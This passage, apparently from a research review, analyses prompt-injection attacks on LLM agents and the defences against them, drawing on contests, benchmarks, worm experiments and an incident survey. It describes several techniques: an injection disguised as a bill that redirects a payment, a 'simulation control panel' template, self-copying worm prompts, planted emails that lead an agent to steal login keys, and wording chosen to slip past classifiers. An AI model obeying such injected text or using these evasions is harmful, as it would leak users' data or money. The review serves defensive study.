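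*PIDP-Attack* (2026) removes the need to guess the user's question by assuming a stronger attacker, who can add text to the query before it reaches the search. Someone who has compromised a service between the user and the model could do this, but a stranger who can only send email could not.

A search may also bring in hostile text that did not match the question. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, traces a case in which a search in the memory system Memora returned twelve harmless facts. The system then added seven past episodes linked to those facts, and one of the episodes contained the attacker's text. In another system, Letta, an instruction from an email entered a part of memory that the agent always sees, and it was still there before the twentieth session. These individual cases do not establish how often this happens, but they show that testing only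 the search results can miss text that reaches the model.

### The whole path at once

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that measured several steps of an attack together, using a simulated mail assistant. A contestant wrote one email, which won if it reached the context window, got past the defences, and made the assistant send a message with specified content to a specified address. On the hardest level, that content had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Contestants could not see the assistant's answer, but they learned which stages their email had passed.

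The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and used two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It drew about 371,000 submissions.

| Stage reached | Submissions | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | |
| Retrieved | 362,000 | 98% |
| Not detected | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant called the mail tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Correct address | 6,100 | 85% |
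| Correct content | 3,000 | 49% |

Only 0.8% of submissions succeeded. The steepest drop came between escaping detection and getting the model to call the tool. The retrieval figure is weak evidence about real mailboxes, because two of the four levels always included the contestant's email, and on the other two the contestants knew the subject of the user's question.

The emails that the detectors caught made the assistant call the tool much more often than the ones they missed. About 34,000 of the roughly 183,000 detected submissions did so, or 19%, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Measuring the rates of evading detection and triggering the tool call separately, then multiplying them, would therefore have predicted a success rate of about 3%, four times the real one.

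Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off here, since wording blunt enough to influence the model is also easier to recognise. This is probably only part of the explanation. Some versions of the task had no detector, only a way of marking outside text as data, so every submission to them counted as undetected. In those versions, attacks on Phi-3 hardly ever succeeded when its context window was long. Some contestants also sent harmless emails to see how the detectors reacted. The failed attacks on Phi-3 and the harmless emails would both lower the success rate of undetected emails even without a trade-off.

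The rate per submission also understates how often persistent teams succeeded. On the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that attacked Microsoft's text classifier eventually beat it, and 17% beat all the defences combined. Successful teams made an average of 89 to 506 submissions before succeeding, depending on the detector. These averages exclude teams that gave up, and are raised by a few teams that needed far more submissions than the rest.

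More mail in the context window did not protect GPT-4o-mini. Attacks on it succeeded least often on the level with only two emails, where the attacker's email came last. Other mail weakened the attack in the invented Tern example, but this result suggests that a red team should not count on that effect.

After the contest, the organisers replayed its attacks on models that had not taken part. GPT-4o called the tool in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47% and GPT-5 in 23%. The organisers also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, write 500 attacks from a list of the contestants' techniques. Without any revision, 18% of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. These rates leave out retrieval and detection, so they are much higher than the contest's 0.8%.

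Chang and colleagues also tracked what happened to their planted emails after the search. They used the mailbox of an Enron employee, whose emails became public along with others from the bankrupt energy company, and had a model write ten questions the owner might often ask. For each question, they planted one email telling the agent to run a program that would steal the user's login keys. The search almost always returned the planted email, even though the agents often reworded the question before searching.

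With GPT-4o, the program ran in 2% to 4% of trials when there was a single agent and in 72% to 80% when there were several. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 22–26% to 36–42%. The researchers suggest that the rate is higher with several agents because the agent that runs programs never receives the email, only a request from another agent it trusts, much as the payment service in the invoice example received only a valid credential. They also changed the wording of the attack for the set-up with several agents, so the number of agents may not account for the whole difference. The tests used ten questions and five repetitions, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its exact size is not.

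### Getting obeyed

The largest tests start with the hostile text already in the model's input. In March and April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts in 44 simulated settings and more than 62,000 successes. Every model broke every type of rule at least once.

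Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while direct ones, typed by the attacker as the user, succeeded in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The comparison wasn't controlled, because contestants chose which method to use, but later results show a similar pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for injections typed into the chat and higher rates for injections that arrived through tools and outside content.

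*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, which allowed only indirect injections. In most tasks, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out the harmful action and gave the user an answer that did not reveal it, a condition that matters for zero-click attacks. For example, an assistant asked to look for urgent mail had to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%.

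Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. The rates were low partly because an attack counted as a success only if the model also hid the harmful action. Gemini carried out the action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 hid it in about a quarter of the attempts in which it carried it out. An attacker who does not mind being noticed afterwards, perhaps because the data has already been stolen, would have a better chance than these rates suggest.

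The organisers collected 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% of them worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One template, which told the model that it was in a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker who doesn't know which model an assistant uses could therefore benefit from developing attacks against the strongest one.

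The drop in success rate from 27.1% in one contest to 3.2% in the next doesn't measure progress. The second contest used newer models, but it also required concealment and set different tasks. The contests also calculated their rates differently. The first got 27.1% by dividing successes by sessions. Dividing its 62,000 successes by its 1.8 million attempts gives only 3.4%, though that figure includes direct injections.

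### One attempt and many

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query in internal tests, so the failure rate fell from 3.77%, presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 0.21%.

Whether 0.21% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and an 88% chance within 1,000. Cards that report results for several numbers of attempts show that attempts are not that independent in practice. The last column below gives the rate calculated from the single-attempt figure, assuming independence.

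| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| The same | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

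The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the last two rows from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

In every row, the risk rises steeply with repeated attempts, tenfold for Opus 5, but more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. This is probably because some tasks are more vulnerable than others. Suppose an attack works half the time on one task in ten and never on the others. A single attempt then succeeds 5% of the time on average. After a few attempts, the attacker has broken the weak task and more attempts don't help, so the success rate levels off at 10%. The formula for independent attempts would give more than 99% after 100 attempts.

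The second contest shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 324 for each of the 37 tasks that counted. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would be expected to succeed in about 80% of the tasks. They succeeded in 13, or 35%. The average rate can therefore overstate or understate the risk to a particular assistant, depending on whether it resembles the tasks that were hard to attack or those that were easy. An attacker who can choose a target will look for an assistant that is easy to attack.

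Comparisons between models are most reliable within a single test, because success rates vary too much across tests. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a single-attempt success rate of 0.5% in the contest, where many entries were weak, and 4.7% when Gray Swan's strong attacks were used. On the test in the table's last two rows, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

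An attack's success also depends on the kind of work the agent is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test, but attacks often succeeded when it was operating a screen. VentureBeat reports that in the system card for the later Opus 4.8, an adaptive attack tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment. The attacks or the environment may have changed between the two coding tests, so the results don't establish that the newer model is worse at coding safely.

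The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, as many as 2.3% of those tasks could be vulnerable at 95% confidence. Anthropic also chose the scenarios itself, and PleaseFix showed how much an attacker can gain from one ordinary browser task.

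All these rates also depend on the attacker's skill. In a copy of the second contest, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks because participants knew more about the target than a real attacker would, but GPT-Red's results show that a more skilled attacker could exceed those rates. OpenAI both trains and tests Astra against GPT-Red, so the model may do better on this test than against an attacker that uses different methods.

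### Steps the tests leave out

A real attacker has to get through every step of a chain, whereas the contests remove several of them.

| Experiment | Search has to find the text | Detector has to miss it | Where the harmful action happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, mail test | Yes | No | Test agents with mail and code tools |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | On two levels of four | In most versions | Simulated mail tool |
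| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | No | No | Simulated tools |
| Dziemian and colleagues | No | No | Simulated tools and web pages |

Unlike EchoLeak's attacker, participants in Dziemian and colleagues' contest could read the conversation before writing their text. They also knew exactly which tool call they had to produce.

None of the four experiments reproduces a commercial product's browser and network rules, although the Copilot chains depended on gaps in them. The simulations count an attack as successful once the model calls the tool correctly. In a product, an allowlist might then block the request, or the attacker might find a way to send data out that the simulation did not include. A model's injection rate therefore measures one step of an attack, not how often a product built on that model leaks data.

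### Harmless calls in sequence

In the contests, a single tool call usually caused the harm. *STAC* (2025) examines sequences in which every call except the last is harmless on its own. One model generates a harmful goal and a series of calls leading to it. The researchers run the series in a simulated environment to confirm that it works, then turn it into a conversation that leads the agent through the calls. Their benchmark contains 483 such sequences, and the agents they tested completed the harmful goal in 91.2% of cases on average.

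This rate is far higher than in either contest, but the attacker had easier conditions. The researchers kept only sequences that had worked in the environment, so the test mostly measures whether an agent will go along with a feasible plan. The attack also takes several turns of conversation. The sender of an injected email normally gets one message, and would have to fit the whole plan into it or find a way to send more, as ChatMate's attacker could.

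The result still matters for how a firm checks an agent's actions. A monitor that approves each call separately is unlikely to stop such a sequence before its last call. Miggo's calendar attack combined two individually harmless actions in the same way. To catch such a combination, a monitor must track where the data came from and who will be able to read it.

### Attacks that spread

An attack can also spread by making each victim's assistant send it to others. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, an experimental worm for mail assistants named after the internet worm of 1988. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the worm's prompt as having three parts: one makes the model give the text priority, another makes it copy the text into its output, and the third does the harm. When the assistant drafts a reply, its search retrieves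 the hostile email, the model copies the prompt into the reply along with private data from the context window, and the recipient's assistant stores that reply.

The researchers tested this on 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, the worm would keep growing only if an infected assistant wrote to more than five uninfected ones, so that it infected more than one on average. Many office workers write that many emails in a day. But the test was a closed simulation, and the recipients would all need assistants that store, retrieve and answer mail as the experiment assumed.

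Morris II put ordinary company descriptions at the top of its emails so that the search would find them, but Chang and colleagues report that this method had a retrieval rate of practically zero in their own tests. With their optimised string and a copy of the question, the search found the worm's email every time, but what the agent then sent depended on the model. GPT-4o included the attacker's phishing link in 84% of trials and the self-copying prompt in 18%, while GPT-4o-mini included the link in 74% and the prompt in 64%. Chang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lower rate of copying the prompt partly to openly suspicious words in it, such as "WORM", so a subtler prompt might spread better.

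Later research moved from mail to agents that share files or messages. AgentHopper, which Brodt and colleagues include in their survey, spreads between coding assistants through Git repositories. An infected repository both stores the instructions and carries them to the next developer. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines how worms spread across different agent platforms in controlled environments, and cites two similar projects, Prompt Infection and ClawWorm.

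*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tests a different kind of worm, in which the language model is the attacker. The worm ran on its own model inside a closed virtual network, where it examined each machine and worked out how to break in. It used public advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended. Better resistance to prompt injection would not stop this kind of worm, because it spreads through conventional flaws and does not need an assistant to read its text.

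## Experiments on breaking the chain

A chain fails if any necessary step fails, so a defender can choose where to break it. A filter can stop hostile text before the model reads it, training can make the model less likely to follow it, and ordinary program code can limit the damage if the model follows it anyway. A defence's test results depend heavily on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that early benchmarks were static, with the same text in a tool's response every time. In an adaptive test, the attacker learns how earlier attempts fared and rewrites them, as a real attacker with his own subscription could.

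### Filters, marks and training

An injection classifier, such as Microsoft's filter in Copilot, is a model trained on examples of injections and harmless text. It scores incoming text, and the application blocks or removes anything that scores too high.

Marking leaves outside text in place but identifies its source to the model. In spotlighting, the application wraps outside text in delimiters and instructs the model never to follow instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on that task. Developers can also train the main model to ignore injected instructions.

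In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their makers' tests. The researchers chose the attack they thought most promising for each defence. Sometimes they trained an attacking model by rewarding successful attacks, and sometimes they had a language model repeatedly rewrite the best injections found so far. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest.

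| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark outside text, or repeat the user's request | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt that a program has optimised | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
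| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. The other defenses target prompt injection. Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of static attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%.

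Many of the successful injections looked like routine office messages. One claimed that company policy required the assistant to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. A classifier strict enough to catch this would also block many genuine messages. EchoLeak's email had also passed Microsoft's classifier by looking much like ordinary office mail.

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The attackers also had extensive computing power and, against the classifiers, could see the confidence score for each attempt, which an outsider normally could not. The experiment therefore shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how often an ordinary one would.

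*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker who sees only how often each injection succeeds. In each of six rounds, a language model uses the results so far to suggest possible reasons why some injections failed, then writes a new one. The targets were simulated agents for tasks such as banking and travel, taken mainly from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every static attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones.

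In one case, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, to which the attacker has added text. The static injection is an instruction to the assistant to transfer money, and PIGuard removes it. The adaptive version is written as part of the bill, with a small verification fee and a notice that the payee's account has changed. It contains no sentence that reads as a command to an assistant. PIGuard lets it through, and the agent pays the attacker.

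The user made this easier by letting the file supply the payee and amount. With PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded in 17% of cases where the user had specified the whole task, 31% where the user had left some details to outside text, and 54% where the user had left the choice of action to that text. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but it is plausible that attacks succeed more often when the user specifies less. LayerX's request that Claude check the calendar and "take care of it" also let whoever had written the calendar entries choose the action.

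When Ma and colleagues gave the attacking model PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell from 28% to 23%, because it wrote texts that passed the filter but influenced the agent less. Contestants in LLMail-Inject seem to have faced the same trade-off.

Newer training methods may do better, but good results against static attacks are weak evidence of that. *RAISED* (2026) presents one such method and claims robustness only against static attacks. The researchers also tried an adaptive attacker, PISmith, but in most set-ups it never had a first success to learn from. They do not count this as evidence of robustness, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

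Nasr and colleagues still consider filters a "useful—but limited" component because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. However, PIGuard reduced the share of tasks that the GPT-4o-mini agent completed when there was no attack from 67% to 44%, because it removed harmless sentences that the agent needed.

### Making the plan before reading the mail

Another approach is to limit what a stranger's text can cause if the model follows it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several such designs. In one, called plan-then-execute, the agent decides which tools to call before it reads anything from outside. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send one email to his address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add another step or change the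 recipient. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version in which the system also checks the plan against fixed security rules before carrying it out.

The calendar entry can still change what the email says. The design also works less well for requests that an agent cannot fully plan before reading the data, such as dealing with today's inbox.

Willison's dual LLM pattern splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads outside text. The privileged model never sees that text or the quarantined model's results, which it refers to only by name. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, extends this pattern. Its privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone, and ordinary code checks each tool call against rules about where its inputs came from.

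### FIDES on a mail example

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a similar system, FIDES, which they built at Microsoft. It attaches a label to every piece of data. One part of the label records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were. Its permitted readers are those allowed to read both:

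S = S₁ ∩ S₂

If Ann and Ben may read an email, and Ben and Carla may read a file, only Ben may read a text that draws on both.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize her last three emails and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails is from a stranger and contains an instruction for the assistant to forward her top message to an outside address.

1. The planning model calls the mail tool. The emails are untrusted, so FIDES stores them in memory and gives the planner only a name for them.
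2. The planner asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to summarise the named emails. FIDES stores the summary under another name and labels it untrusted.
3. The planner asks to send the summary to the manager. Before the tool runs, ordinary code checks that the choice of tool and the recipient came from trusted text. Both came from the user's request, so the message goes out.

The stranger's instruction reaches only the isolated model, which cannot send mail. If the planner opened the emails itself, its whole context would become untrusted and the check would block the message. A firm can add a secrecy rule that every recipient must be among the permitted readers, so the summary could go out only if the manager was already allowed to read all three emails.

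Some requests depend on what an email contains, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if somebody has asked for one. FIDES can limit the isolated model to answering yes or no. That one-bit answer is too small to carry an instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one strong static attack. After they removed misjudged cases, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. Hiding the emails was therefore not enough, because the planner could still open them. Testing only a static attack matters less here than it would for a filter, because the policy checks do not depend on how the attacker words the text.

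The protection made the agent less useful. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent with the same policy checks, but average task completion falls from 84% with the unprotected agent to 50% with FIDES. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, handled the hidden data better and raised completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68%. A better model cannot recover every lost task, however, because some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids.

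FIDES also leaves several gaps. An attacker can still make the isolated model produce a false or empty summary. The defense also depends on correct labels. In the experiment, the researchers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, but a firm cannot do this for attacks it has not seen. An attacker who can observe the order of the agent's tool calls may learn something from it, as ZombieAgent's attacker did from the order of web requests. The tested version does not check the answer shown to the user, and EchoLeak leaked data through such an answer. According to the paper, a designer can apply the checks there too.

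### What the hard limits cost

Ma and colleagues also ran their adaptive attacker against CaMeL and other designs that restrict actions. These are their results for GPT-4o-mini on 57 AgentDojo tasks.

| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
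| Progent, which restricts tool calls to suit the request | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE, which checks where sensitive inputs came from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The adaptive attack sometimes scores lower than the static one because the experiment required new wording, and blunt commands already worked well on poorly defended agents.

CaMeL was the most secure, with attack success between 0% and 1.8% on the five models tested. Its few failures were all in travel tasks. Costa and colleagues also found apparent attack successes in travel tasks, but judged on inspection that none really breached their policy, so some of CaMeL's failures may also be distorted answers rather than forbidden actions. But CaMeL reduced the number of tasks the GPT-4o-mini agent completed from 38 to 15, a failure rate of three-quarters that would make the agent hard to sell.

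Progent and ROPE appear to offer a better trade-off, but Ma is also the lead author of the ROPE paper, so an independent test would be useful. Progent relies on a language model to write its rules, which an attacker could target. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's own developers attacked this component and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the two models tested with Progent completed fewer than 7% of tasks. ROPE kept most of the GPT-4o-mini agent's usefulness there, at 43% compared with 47% for no defence.

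### The Rule of Two

A developer who does not want to build label tracking can remove a whole capability. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, within one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent.

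Meta illustrates the rule with a mail assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer could break the chain by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by running it in a test environment that contains no private data, by letting it write only to trusted recipients, or by requiring a person to approve each draft. A mail assistant is of little use without access to the mailbox, so in practice the choice is between restricting senders and restricting outgoing mail.

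The rule is easy to apply, but it depends on the developer correctly identifying what the system can do. Before EchoLeak, a reviewer might have concluded that Copilot could not communicate externally because it could not send email on its own, but it could do so through the images in its answers. Meta also states that the rule does not prevent false answers, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

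### Closing exits and forbidding actions

Like the contests, these benchmarks leave out browser and network rules, so the best evidence on how data leaves a system comes from the attacks on commercial products and the fixes that followed.

A strict content security policy fails if its allowlist includes a service that forwards requests, as the Copilot chains showed, or an expired domain, as in ForcedLeak. After CamoLeak, GitHub stopped loading images automatically. That fix doesn't depend on a correct allowlist, but users also lose useful images.

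These measures protect only the browser. Two of ReLeak's exit routes ran on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft also has to restrict where its background processes and code sandbox can connect. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing requests only to addresses that trusted sources have returned, never to ones the agent has composed. OpenAI's first repair after ShadowLeak didn't require addresses to come from trusted sources, so the ZombieAgent attack was still possible.

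A vendor can also forbid an action altogether. After Zenity Labs showed that a calendar invitation could make the Comet browser's agent read files from the user's disk, Perplexity blocked the agent from accessing local files. The ban works however persuasive the invitation is, because it doesn't depend on the model's decision. Users can no longer have the agent open local files for them, which is probably a small loss in a web browser. The ban does not stop the related attack on a password manager, because the agent reached the password manager through the browser and the user's open session.

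### Asking the user

Approval prompts allow an action only if the user agrees to it, so they work only if she reads them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The high rate alone does not prove that users are careless, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands.

In a test that Anthropic ran, testers caught a dangerous command in only 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made this kind of automated review the default on several plans and says it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested.

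Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, so an outside replication would help. The classifier is also a model, and an attacker who could keep rewriting a command would probably get past it more than 11% of the time. Still, the decline over a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The same article describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring.

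*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether users are better protected when they set general rules once. In a simulated day, an assistant took 18 actions. Some participants approved each action, some relied on the assistant to ask when it was unsure, and some wrote standing rules first. The users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which gives the number of participants as 113. A system such as FIDES therefore probably needs policies written by the vendor or a security team.

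People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual prompts. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of the prompts. Many of those rejections presumably concern the quality of the work rather than its safety. But plan-then-execute produces a plan before the agent reads any hostile text, and that would be a good time to ask the user for approval.

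### Layers or hard limits

Developers of the leading models prefer to layer training, classifiers, monitoring and confirmation, each of which stops some of what the others miss. They can point to falling injection rates, such as those OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. The AutoDojo results give this view some support. With no added defence, the adaptive attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 1.8% of cases. CaMeL reduced that to 0.5% but also reduced completed tasks from 70% to 40%, which would be a poor trade-off for many uses.

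Other researchers hold that only limits outside the model count as security. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blog post that welcomes Meta's rule, complains that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still claim prompt injection can be fixed. On this view, a low average attack success rate offers little reassurance, because attackers can choose weak targets and keep trying. Ma and colleagues also gave their attacker only six rounds, and a criminal might persist for far longer.

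The sides in this dispute do not correspond neatly to employers. Staff at three leading laboratories helped break the twelve defences, and Microsoft developed FIDES but also runs a classifier in Copilot. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential alone does not establish which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to keep the agent's tasks within permitted bounds.

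The two sides differ over how much failure an application can tolerate. A 0.2% chance of a misleading summary may be acceptable, but the same chance of losing the firm's passwords, repeated across every employee and message, is not. The evidence favors hard limits for preventing theft and code execution, because they block a forbidden request however the attacker words it. They do little to prevent false summaries, for which filters and training are still the main protection.

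### Two chains on paper

The table applies each defence to EchoLeak and to CVE-2025-53773, in which hidden text made GitHub Copilot turn off its approval prompts and run a command. The table's entries are inferences from how the defences work, since nobody ran these tests on the two products.

| Defence | EchoLeak | CVE-2025-53773 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Already present, and the email passed it | Might catch crude text, but the attacker can reword it |
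| Marking or training | Lowers the chance that the model obeys | Lowers the chance that the model obeys |
| Plan-then-execute | Does not stop it, since the plan to search and answer stays the same | Stops the settings change if the plan allows no such edit |
| FIDES | Stops the data leaving only if the policy also covers the displayed answer | Stops the settings change if the hidden text is labelled untrusted |
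| Rule of Two | Stops it only if the developer counts images as communication | Requires supervision of the settings change as well as the command |
| Closed exit routes | Stop the image request | Do not stop the command from running |
| Ban on one action | A ban on outside images stops the image request | A ban on editing the agent's own settings stops the chain before the command |
| Approval prompt | Does not help, since loading an image triggers no prompt | Gives the user one chance to notice the settings change |

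Plan-then-execute protects poorly against EchoLeak because the attacker needed no extra tool call, only influence over the wording of an answer that Copilot was going to write anyway. Displaying a chat assistant's answers therefore requires the same checks as sending mail.

In the coding case, the least disruptive way to break the chain is to stop the agent from changing its settings file. Developers often want an agent to edit files and run tests after reading a bug report, so blocking every action that follows outside text would make it nearly useless. They rarely need it to change its own permissions. But the ban has to cover every file that can affect those permissions, including the others that Rehberger reported and the settings of any other agent in the same folder.

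## What incident surveys and field observation show

Case reports and experiments show what an attacker could do to an LLM application, but not how often attackers do it. Surveys of published attacks and searches of the public web for hidden instructions give a better idea of frequency, but neither covers private mailboxes, where several of the most serious exploit chains began.

### Thirty-six published attacks

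Brodt and colleagues applied their seven-stage kill chain to thirty-six cases dated from February 2023 to January 2026. The cases include real incidents and studies, and most are researchers' demonstrations. In at least three, the attacker typed the prompt directly, so the attack did not require an assistant to read text from a stranger. Brodt and colleagues call the cases "prominent" and "popular" but give no selection criteria where they present them.

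For each case, the researchers recorded what the attacker did at each stage, or entered a dash if the attack skipped that stage. The last two columns below give the number of attacks that lasted beyond one answer and the number that spread to other agents, applications or users.

| Period | Cases | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | Persisted | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
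| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 17 | 11 |

The survey's text does not always match these figures. Twenty-two attacks reached four or more stages, but the abstract gives "at least" 21 and the introduction "at least" 15, which is the number for the last period alone. Neither statement is strictly false. For 2024, the text gives two five-stage attacks where the table has three, and it puts persistent attacks at five in one passage and six in another. A recount of the individual entries gives three five-stage attacks and five persistent ones. The errors are small, but the table is the better source for anyone quoting the survey.

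Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have covered steadily more of the kill chain. The average number of stages rose from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.75 in 2024 and 3.95 in the last period. Most of that growth came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on only three cases. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% of twelve cases in 2024 to 71% of twenty-one cases afterwards, but chance could easily produce that difference in groups this small.

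Some of the growth also depends on how the survey defines persistence. The survey counts a hostile email or a ticket in a task tracker as persistent because the application may retrieve it again. It does not count the web pages used to attack Bing Chat in 2023 or CamoLeak's hidden GitHub comment, although these also remain until somebody removes them. Counting the web pages would raise both Bing Chat attacks from three stages to four.

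The targets also changed. The three cases from 2023 involved search assistants and a model that reads images, while thirteen of the last twenty-one involved coding or office assistants. An attacker has few places to leave instructions for a chatbot without memory or access to a mailbox. The survey is therefore better evidence that products gained features worth attacking than that attackers became more skilful.

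### Remote control, and whether more stages do more harm

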